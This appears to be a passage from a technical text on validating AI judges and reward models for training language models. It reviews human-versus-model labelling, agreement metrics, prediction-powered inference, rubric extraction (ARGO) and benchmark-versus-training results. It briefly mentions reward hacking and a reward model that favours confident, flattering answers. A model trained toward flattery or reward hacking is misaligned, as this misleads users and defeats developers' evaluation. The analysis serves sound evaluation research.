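The HyPER predictor also estimates how much a human label helps with each kind of pair. Human labels helped most with prompts that raised moderate safety concerns and with moderately complex requests, such as those with several goals or constraints. Miranda suggests that simple requests don't need a person, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for models. A crowd worker's label may help a lot with a request that has three conditions but very little with a long legal question, for which the developer would need a lawyer.

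People also have a larger advantage on matters of taste. The Skywork researchers relabelled their human-verified pairs in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions (%) | Subjective questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without AI tools | 81 | 76 |
| Language models guided by similar human labels | 93 | 84 |

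People without AI tools matched the verified labels more often than language models did, by 6 points on objective questions and 13 on subjective ones. Guided models did better than unaided people on both, but the comparison probably favours the models because the people who made the verified labels had also used language models. Still, the table suggests that a person's time is often better spent producing a carefully checked example for models to follow than labelling many pairs quickly.

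The best division of work between people and models also changes as models improve. Mathematics was one of GPT-3.5's weakest subjects as a labeller in Li and colleagues' study, but by 2025 the Skywork team preferred language models to their own annotators for mathematics and code. Developers therefore have to check again where people are needed whenever they get a new labelling model. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes an online retail system that makes this decision for each item. The system estimates whether a quick AI label will do, whether the model should reason at length first, or whether both are likely to fail and a person should decide. The operator can use the human decisions to improve the automated labels.

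### When the AI labeller is confidently wrong

A simpler approach is to accept an AI label when the model is confident and ask a person when it is not. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes an earlier system of this kind that aims to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. This saves money if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but often it isn't. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 mostly reported confidence between 90% and 100%, but were much less accurate than that. GPT-4o's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 to 47 points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

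Suppose the model is confident about 8,500 of the 10,000 pairs and gets 1,400 of these wrong. It is unsure about the other 1,500 and gets 600 wrong. If people relabel 700 of the unsure pairs, they correct about 280 errors and leave 17.2% of all labels wrong. Relabeling every unsure pair would more than double the budget and still leave 14% wrong, because nobody would check the pairs the model was confident about.

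A second model may not reveal an automated judge's confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 errors that one automated judge had made with high confidence. On 82 of them, the median verdict of a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer. A developer who sent people only the cases where the judge and the panel disagreed would have caught one of the 83 errors. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the human labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that wrong labels accounted for most of the apparent confident errors on one test, HaluEval. But a developer can't tell whether the judge or the label is wrong without having someone check the case.

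RLTHF has a similar weakness. Suppose GPT-4o nearly always prefers the falsely reassuring answer about chest pain. The reward model learns this pattern strongly, so the wrong labels go to the top of the list, where the method treats them as reliable. The few pairs on which GPT-4o correctly chose the cautious answer go to the bottom, where the method may automatically reverse their labels. Xu and colleagues have people check a few pairs from the top, but fewer than 0.1% of the dataset, and only to see whether GPT-4o has badly misunderstood the task. If GPT-4o were wrong on 3% of those pairs, all about symptoms, the check would still show 97% agreement.

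A developer can guard against this by spending part of the human budget on randomly chosen pairs, including ones that every model is confident about. If a kind of mistake affects 2% of confident labels, a random sample of 200 of those labels will contain four examples on average and has a 98% chance of containing at least one. Random labels correct few errors directly, as the worked example showed, but they can reveal a kind of error that the selection method would never have sent to a person. They also let the developer estimate how often the AI labels are wrong overall, which a sample of only the hardest pairs would exaggerate. After the developer finds a new kind of error, people can label similar pairs, and the models can use those labels as examples.

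## Measuring how closely an automated evaluator matches people

A random sample of human labels also lets a developer measure the prediction gap between an evaluator and people. Developers need to measure this gap before training, to decide whether the evaluator is good enough to supply rewards, and again during training, because the policy's outputs change.

### Designing a validation study

The developer starts by drawing outputs at random from the current policy. Answers from an older checkpoint or a public reward-model benchmark are easier to get, but an evaluator can be far more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having two judges grade two small open models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. The measure was Youden's J, the share of correct answers that a judge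 accepts plus the share of wrong answers that it rejects, minus one. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. The other judge showed a similar gap, but the gaps were much smaller in mathematics. A policy late in training may differ from its starting point as much as these two models differ from each other, so a judge's previously measured error rates may no longer apply.

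People then label the outputs without seeing the evaluator's verdicts, because a rater who knows that an answer scored 9 out of 10 may look for reasons to agree. At least three people should label each output independently, so that the developer can measure how often people agree with one another. If the evaluator agrees with people 80% of the time, that would be poor for arithmetic, but it could be close to the highest rate achievable for a choice between two wedding speeches, where people often disagree with one another.

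The judge and the physicians have to be measured on equal terms. If the developer compares each of three physicians with the majority of all three, each physician has an advantage over the judge because the majority includes that physician's own vote. Comparing both the judge and one physician with the other two physicians removes this advantage.

A measured agreement of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 100 outputs and about 3.5 points with 400. Collecting three labels for each of 400 outputs, at five minutes per label, takes 100 hours and costs about $11,100 at Mercor's average rate. That is roughly 0.1% of the cost of having people judge a million answers. The outputs should come from many prompts, because several answers to one prompt often share the same faults and so add less information.

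### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) used a language-model judge to compare several training methods. To validate the judge, experts applied its criteria to 1,920 outputs. They agreed with it on 98.4% of verdicts about safety and 84.8% of verdicts about whether a refusal offered helpful alternatives.

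Two raters often agree by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other, as the HealthBench marks showed, so these figures may be less impressive than they look.

Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters and can handle missing labels. But chance-corrected measures also depend on the share of outputs that are good. The table shows how measured agreement changes as training improves the policy, for a judge that passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones.

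| Measure | 77% of outputs are good | 95% of outputs are good |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 89% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Raw agreement rises and kappa falls, although the judge passes good and bad outputs at the same rates as before. J stays the same, but it doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes more often. A judge that passed 70% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones would also have a J of 0.65. The two judges could affect training very differently, because a policy can learn to produce the bad outputs that a lenient judge passes. A validation study should therefore report both error rates.

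A judge can also have a large bias despite high agreement with people. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a model's pass rate by up to 15 points. The bias can differ between models, so in the worst case the judge can reliably rank two models only if their true pass rates differ by more than 30 points.

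A judge can penalise improvement. If it marks multiple-choice answers by comparing them with its own, and a policy learns to answer correctly where the judge is wrong, the policy's score falls. Dorner and colleagues tested this by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to simulate a series of better models. GPT-4's labels were 84% accurate, but ranking the models by those labels badly distorted their true order.

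### Rank correlation and the level of the scores

Many evaluators give scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the evaluator's ranking of outputs matches people's, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Neither changes if the evaluator adds a point to every score, so a high correlation doesn't mean the scores match.

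*CogEvol* (2026) describes models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. The reward for web pages combined scores from model judges with the results of a program that operated each page's controls in a browser. To check the reward, people who could not see it rated 128 pages from 0 to 5. The rank correlation between the reward and their ratings was 0.75, but when both were rescaled to 0–1, the mean reward was 0.54 and the mean human rating was 0.25.

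If the reward were too high by the same amount on every page, the error would cancel in GRPO but would still mislead a developer who reported 0.54 as a measure of quality.

The correlation of 0.75 may also overstate how useful the reward is for training. The sample contained eight pages for each of eight prompts from both a small, weak model and a large, strong one. An evaluator could get a fairly high correlation just by telling the two models apart, but GRPO depends on distinguishing pages that the same model made for the same prompt. Correlations within each such group of pages would be a better test. The ratings also appear to come from a single person, so there is no rate of agreement between people for comparison.

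Some of the disagreement was deliberate. The reward gave zero to 18 pages that failed basic checks, including pages that looked complete but did not respond to input. The rater gave 13 of them some credit, and the rater's average score across all 18 was 0.32 out of 5. The team kept the rule because giving partial credit, as the rater did, would have taught the policy to make attractive pages that did not work.

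### Calibration

When an evaluator gives probabilities, the developer can check whether they match how often people make each choice. If a reward model gives a 75% chance that people will prefer the first answer, people should prefer it in about 75% of such pairs. Developers usually group pairs by predicted probability, compare each group's average prediction with how often people preferred the first answer, and average the differences across groups.

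An evaluator can be well calibrated without being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. If the order of two answers is random, a reward model that always gives the first a 50% chance of being preferred is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them. An evaluator that is overconfident about medicine and underconfident about law may also look well calibrated overall because the errors cancel out, so developers need to check calibration separately for each subject.

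### Deciding whether a judge may replace a person

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one based on whether a judge represents a group of people about as well as a member of that group does.

Suppose three physicians and an automated judge mark the same 100 answers. The test sets aside one physician, then compares that physician's marks and the judge's with those of the other two physicians. Say the physician matches the other two better on 20 answers, the judge matches them better on 15, and 65 are ties. Ties count for both, so the physician does at least as well as the judge on 85% of answers, and the judge does at least as well as the physician on 80%.

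The judge is allowed to be slightly worse than the physician because it costs less. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance, ε, at 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The judge wins if a statistical test shows that the physician's advantage is smaller than ε. Here the advantage is 5 points, and 100 answers are enough to rule out an advantage of 20 points but not one of 10, so the judge wins if ε is 0.2 and loses if it is 0.1.

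The test repeats this for each physician and corrects for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the physicians.

A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. The allowance, ε, is largest for experts because their labels cost the most, but experts often judge the questions where mistakes do the most harm. The developer of a medical assistant could choose a smaller ε or require the judge to win against every physician.

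Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results varied between criteria within a dataset. On skin lesion images, all the models they tested passed on the colour criteria but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, so a developer should test each criterion separately. The test needs at least three annotators, and usually 50 to 100 items when ε is 0.2 or 100 to 150 when it is 0.1.

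It also needs the same people to label many of the same items, which crowd workers often don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. For each item, it draws three human labels, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much agreement changes across all items. It repeats this many times with different samples. The judge passes if the results show that replacing a person increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human labels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, the mixed labels must stay clearly above 0.56.

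Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. The share rose to 47% when each model used whichever prompt worked best. The 47% is probably a little too high, because trying several prompts on the same data gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has known correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

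Passing the test means little when people barely agree with one another. In simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below an alpha of 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of the datasets they examined in which people chose between generated outputs fell below this threshold.

The test also favours judges that agree with the majority. In another simulation, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. A developer who wants to represent both groups can run the test separately on each group's labels.

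### Correcting a large automated sample with a small human one

A judge that makes mistakes can still help to measure a policy's quality if the developer knows its error rates. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 health answers, and physicians mark 400 of these answers, drawn at random. Their marks show that the judge passes 95% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If θ is the true share of good answers, then

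0.80 = 0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ)

which gives θ = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. This correction is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator and dates from 1978. Researchers have used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The 0.65 in the denominator is the judge's J. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the measured rates, about 1.5 times here and about 11 times if J is 0.09. Fiedler found that using a judge's error rates on one model to correct its scores for another can reverse a comparison. In biology, a corrected estimate showed the better model as worse, with high apparent confidence.

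Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled answers. In the example, physicians would pass about 308 of the 400 labelled answers and the judge about 321. The judge's pass rate is therefore too high by 13/400, or about 3 points, and the corrected pass rate is again about 77%.

The physicians' labels alone also give 308/400, or 77%, but the judge makes the estimate more precise. The judge's error varies less from one answer to the next than the physicians' verdicts do, because the judge is right about 89% of the time. A sample of 400 therefore measures the average error more precisely than it measures the pass rate.

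Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of the PPI estimate:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + Var(judge − human)/m

Here p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of answers with only a judge's verdict, and m is the number with human labels. In the example, the variance is 0.16/9,600 + 0.107/400, or about 0.000284. Using the human labels alone, it is 0.178/400, or about 0.000444. Reaching the lower variance without the judge would take 0.178/0.000284, or about 630, human labels instead of 400.

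A tuned version called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when the judge is less reliable. The table applies the formulas from Chen and colleagues to the same example.

| Method | 95% margin of error (points) | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | ±4.1 | 400 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.6 | 330 |
| PPI | ±3.3 | 630 |
| PPI++ | ±3.1 | 730 |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to measure the judge's error rates and ignores how many of the 400 answers the physicians passed. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen. PPI can still be less precise than using the human labels alone if the judge is poor, but PPI++ avoids this by reducing the judge's weight towards zero.

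### How many human labels a judge can save

In the example, the judge makes each human label worth less than two. Dorner and colleagues show that even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the number of human labels is effectively multiplied by at most

1 / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. The judge in the example has an r² of 0.47, so it could make 400 labels worth at most about 750. A tenfold saving would need a correlation of about 0.95.

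Their main result is that r² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate at its task than the model it judges. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

For example, suppose a model answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A judge answers the same questions, also gets 95 right, and marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. At best, the judge's five mistakes fall on different questions from the model's, so it flags all five of the model's wrong answers but also five correct ones. Half of its flags are then false, r² is about 0.47, and 100 human labels are worth at most 190.

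The proof assumes that human labels are correct and come from a random sample of outputs, that both people and the judge give pass-or-fail verdicts, and that the corrected estimate is unbiased. A slightly weaker limit holds for judges that score on a continuous scale.

The limit doesn't apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model, for instance because it can see a reference answer. Even so, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings greater than a factor of two on two benchmarks, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones. This is a serious problem for developers of the most capable models, who may have no stronger judge to use. However, the result concerns how precisely a judge can help measure a policy's average quality, not how well a policy can learn from the judge's rewards.

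Choosing which outputs people label may save more labeling effort. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate every output and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the kinds of output where the model predicts human ratings poorly. Because the developer sets each output's chance of selection, the estimate can be corrected for the uneven sampling. The paper also gives a way to calculate, before a study begins, how many human ratings it will need.

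### Turning a reward model into a readable rubric

All these methods treat people's labels as the standard, so they can't reveal a bias that the evaluator shares with the people it learned from. One way to find such a bias is to work out what the reward model rewards and ask whether that is what the developer wants.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), a method that OpenAI developed. One language model writes candidate rubrics. A second model, which stays fixed, uses each rubric to judge pairs of answers that the reward model has already scored. A rubric earns a higher reward the more closely the resulting preference probabilities match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning trains the first model to write better rubrics, and its prompt also changes to include feedback on earlier attempts.

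The team applied ARGO to two reward models, one that had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one that had learned from experts who knew more about OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first model ranked relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and usable content was "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The rubric also favored answers that confidently accepted the user's premise, and included a possible penalty for too much caution.

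The experts' rubric favoured accuracy, following instructions exactly and leaving out extras. It penalised invented details and false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on the ordinary users' preferences could make a model more flattering and more likely to state falsehoods confidently. The two groups judged different prompts and answers, so the rubrics don't show how much of the difference came from the people.

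ARGO also showed that a reward model for web page design gave more weight to content and appearance than to whether the page worked. In one pair, it rated the page with the better layout higher even though some of that page's buttons were broken.

On new pairs, the rubrics for ordinary users were about 76% accurate when ARGO trained on the reward model's scores and about 64% accurate when it trained on the users' original choices. The team thinks these scores were easier to learn because they smooth out noise in individual choices. If the 76% measures agreement with the reward model, as elsewhere in the study, the rubrics still fail to predict about a quarter of the reward model's preferences. They could easily miss a bias that affects only a few kinds of question.

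Sodhi and colleagues note that ARGO writes a single rubric for each domain, which may be too coarse when different tasks need different standards. They also don't know whether deleting an unwanted criterion from a rubric would produce a better policy. Testing that would require training policies on the edited rubrics and checking whether the unwanted behaviour declines without new problems appearing.

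## Whether a more accurate evaluator trains a better model

Suppose evaluator X agrees with people on 85% of a fixed set of pairs and evaluator Y agrees on 80%. Y can still be the better one to train against, although most developers would choose X. Any one of three things that the agreement rates don't measure can make Y better: which mistakes each evaluator makes, how well it will score the outputs that the policy writes later in training, and how far apart it places good and bad outputs.

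### Which mistakes the evaluator makes

Two evaluators can have the same accuracy but affect training differently, because accuracy counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Suppose evaluator X's mistakes all favour answers that sound certain, while evaluator Y's follow no pattern. Y's mistakes largely cancel out, as raters' errors do, but X's all push the policy towards sounding certain.

Some mistakes do no harm, and a few even help. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) worked this out for policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. They analysed a simplified case with one prompt and a fixed list of possible answers. If the answers have nothing in common, training raises or lowers the weight behind each answer's probability at this rate:

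push = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

An evaluator's error in scoring an answer hardly matters if the policy almost never writes that answer. The error is also usually harmless if the mistaken reward is still below the policy's average reward, because training then makes the answer rarer.

Suppose the policy can give three answers to the question about chest pain. The bad one diagnoses a pulled muscle, the mediocre one mentions the heart but no emergency symptoms, and the best one mentions the heart and the emergency symptoms. The table shows how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from each answer when the evaluator correctly scores them −1, 0.8 and 1, and when it wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1.

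| Answer | Starting probability | Push with correct rewards | Push when the mediocre answer gets −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 89% | −0.178 | −0.018 |
| Mediocre | 10% | +0.160 | −0.002 |
| Best | 1% | +0.018 | +0.020 |

With correct rewards, the weight of the mediocre answer grows about nine times as fast as that of the best one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and then learns slowly because the best answer is rare and only slightly better rewarded. The harsh evaluator is less accurate because it can't tell a mediocre answer from a bad one, but it leads the policy directly to the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay under correct rewards can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

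They saw a similar effect when they trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. But in other cases with one easy instruction, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so a developer can't know in advance which to use. Rubrics raise the same problem, since they usually give partial credit.

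### How far apart the scores are

A policy learns from differences between the rewards for its answers. A reward model that ranks 16 answers perfectly has 100% accuracy, but if it scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51, the policy has little to learn from because every reward is close to the average.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when reward variance is low, both the evaluator's reward and the true reward can rise only slowly. Reward variance is the average squared difference between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward for that prompt. Their lower bound on training time is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

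To test this, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. A reward model called ArmoRM labelled the preference data and assessed the trained policies in place of people. The team fitted five reward models to these labels, varying how many of the training pairs the policy had generated. They made another reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows some of these evaluators on a common scale.

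| Evaluator | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs (%) | Accuracy on other models' outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66 | 63 |
| Trained half on the policy's outputs | 0.56 | 64 | 76 |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.31 | 59 | 76 |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100 | 100 |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed version ranked every pair correctly but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, training on a less accurate reward model raised the policy's ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass through the prompts, the correlation between an evaluator's variance and the policy's true improvement was 0.83. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of evaluators, one of which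 was built to be accurate but hard to learn from.

Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Reward models that did well on other models' outputs but poorly on the policy's own outputs trained the policy poorly.

High reward variance does not guarantee a better model either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training on it raised its own scores the most but did not produce the largest gain in true reward. The best of the four also differed from policy to policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

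The training method may change how much variance matters. Razin and colleagues mostly used RLOO, which compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. GRPO also divides the differences by the spread of rewards within the group. This should make it less sensitive to scores that are close together, but it also magnifies noise if the small differences are mostly noise.

### RewardBench 2 and other public tests

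Public benchmarks are the easiest way to compare reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built one of the more demanding ones, with 1,865 prompts, and checked whether a reward model's score on it predicts how well the model works in use (*RewardBench 2*, 2025). About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

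The prompts cover factual accuracy, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Another set has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, by more than the correct answers' scores differ from each other.

RewardBench 2 used a different method for each subject to determine which answers were correct. For example, programs checked whether answers followed exact instructions, and two language models had to agree on factual accuracy. People checked much of the data by hand, but the benchmark mostly measures correctness rather than which of two acceptable answers people would prefer. Another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes human votes from Chatbot Arena. The choice between the two may matter less than one would expect, because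 across 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on PPE, RM-Bench and the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues first tested best-of-n. One model wrote 16 answers to each prompt in seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. A strong correlation is expected because best-of-n depends only on which answer ranks first, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

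They then used 17 reward models to train an early version of Tülu 3 with PPO. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, and the early version averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table groups the reward models by the model they were built on and the prompts in their preference data.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu 3, with prompts like those used in PPO | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
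| Two built on Tülu 3, with other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built on Tülu 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was the best at picking answers, but PPO with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. PPO with a reward model that scored 49.8 raised the average by 6.1 points. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not close the gap. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 are closely related, since they come from the same base model and differ only in their later training.

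Among the nine well-matched reward models, a 19-point gap on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policies after PPO. Very poor reward models did train worse policies, so a benchmark can rule out bad reward models even if it can't rank the good ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished model.

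The experiment doesn't show why lineage matters, and it covers only one policy. The advice also conflicts with a common precaution, choosing a judge from another family to avoid self-preference. Malik and colleagues found that reward models also slightly favored their own base model, scoring its outputs higher than other reward models did. A developer may have to accept some of this bias to get a reward that trains the policy well.

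Other experiments found that benchmark scores predict training results poorly. Shang and colleagues trained each of four small policies against 13 reward models, using ArmoRM as the reference. They also tried a modified accuracy score that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse answers all score below the policy's average. This score usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. When Wang and colleagues compared reward models for Nemotron-Cascade, susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more than the RewardBench score.

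The same problem affects judges that write out their reasoning. *R-Align* (2026) compares two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored similarly on three benchmarks. Each supplied the reward for training a policy with 8 billion parameters. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests. The other policy's performance collapsed on general questions, science, coding and following instructions.

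### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which some judges reason before choosing between two stories and others give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the verdict-only judges usually trained better policies.

The researchers took 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on these pairs to serve as the reference evaluator. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 more pairs, which the team used to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy in this study therefore means agreement with the reference evaluator.

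For each story prompt, the policy wrote two stories. A small judge compared them in both orders, and the team discarded the pair if the verdicts cancelled out. The team then trained the policy on the remaining pairs with DPO and repeated the cycle with new stories from the updated policy. Every ten steps, the team saved sample stories for the reference evaluator to compare with others.

They turned these comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. The table shows the highest rating the policy reached when trained with each kind of judge. The last column converts the difference in ratings into how often the reference evaluator would prefer the policy trained by the answer-only judge.

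| Policy size (billions) | Judge size (billions) | Lead with answer-only judge (Elo) | Implied win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | 45 |
| 1.7 | 4 | +113 | 66 |
| 4 | 0.6 | +41 | 56 |
| 4 | 1.7 | +145 | 70 |
| 4 | 4 | +135 | 69 |
| 4 | 8 | +41 | 56 |
| 4 | 14 | +269 | 82 |
| 8 | 4 | +302 | 85 |

The answer-only judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the margin was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains. Their ratings fell by an average of 130 points between the peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others.

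Further training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version trained a better policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest that rewarding a judge only for its verdict may lead it to learn reasoning that works on familiar stories but fails on new ones written by the policy, though they did not test this.

The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse at training models. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so the training method may explain the difference. The reference evaluator was also an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family, so it may give high scores to the same responses as the small answer-only judges, even when people wouldn't.

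A follow-up check suggests the choice of reference matters. A different and much larger Qwen3 judge compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings and preferred the policy trained by the answer-only judge in 42 of them, or 52.5%. With so few pairs, a result this close to half can't confirm or refute the main result.

No people read the final stories, and some readers might have objected to them. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best version of a policy trained with an answer-only judge had the same opening line. Each story may look good when compared with one other, but a person who asked for several would soon notice the repetition. The main experiments also covered only creative writing, where no program can check the result.

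### When users want different things

A benchmark with one correct answer per prompt is a weak test of an evaluator that must serve people with different preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests such evaluators on 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with the user's earlier questions and a list of points that the user wanted covered. A language model wrote one answer that covers those points and another that avoids them.

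Human annotators rated how well the answers met the user's own criteria. The preferred answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5. Ma and colleagues say the answers in each pair were equally good in other respects, but the rejected ones were rated somewhat less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 compared with 4.9 or more. An evaluator could therefore get some pairs right by judging general quality instead of the user's criteria.

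The most accurate evaluator, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. It had no information about the user, so it could succeed only where the user's wishes matched common preferences or where general quality indicated the right answer. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made evaluators less accurate on average. Most improved again when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

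Ma and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts training results by using six reward models with a policy of only half a billion parameters. A larger language model judged the policy's answers against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

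These figures do not support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts training results. With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They measured each reward model's accuracy precisely, on hundreds of pairs, but that does not make up for having so few reward models to rank. For now, a developer whose users differ has no reliable benchmark for choosing the best evaluator for training.

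### A trial run before choosing

The most direct way to choose between evaluators is to train a policy with each one for a short time and compare the results. Tests that don't require training can shorten the list first. The developer can drop evaluators that often disagree with people on the current policy's outputs, then have each remaining evaluator score several answers to each of a few hundred prompts to see whether the scores differ enough for the policy to learn from.

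Each trial should start from the same policy and use the same prompts and settings. People should then compare the trained policies' answers to new prompts without knowing which evaluator trained which policy. They should also compare each trained policy with the starting one, because training might have made both worse. With 400 comparisons between two policies, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. At five minutes each, those comparisons cost about $3,700 at Mercor's average rate.

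An independent evaluator can replace people for some of these comparisons. It should not have supplied the rewards or the labels used to train the evaluators under test, and it should preferably come from another model family. The developer can use it to track every saved version of the policy and ask people to judge only a few versions.

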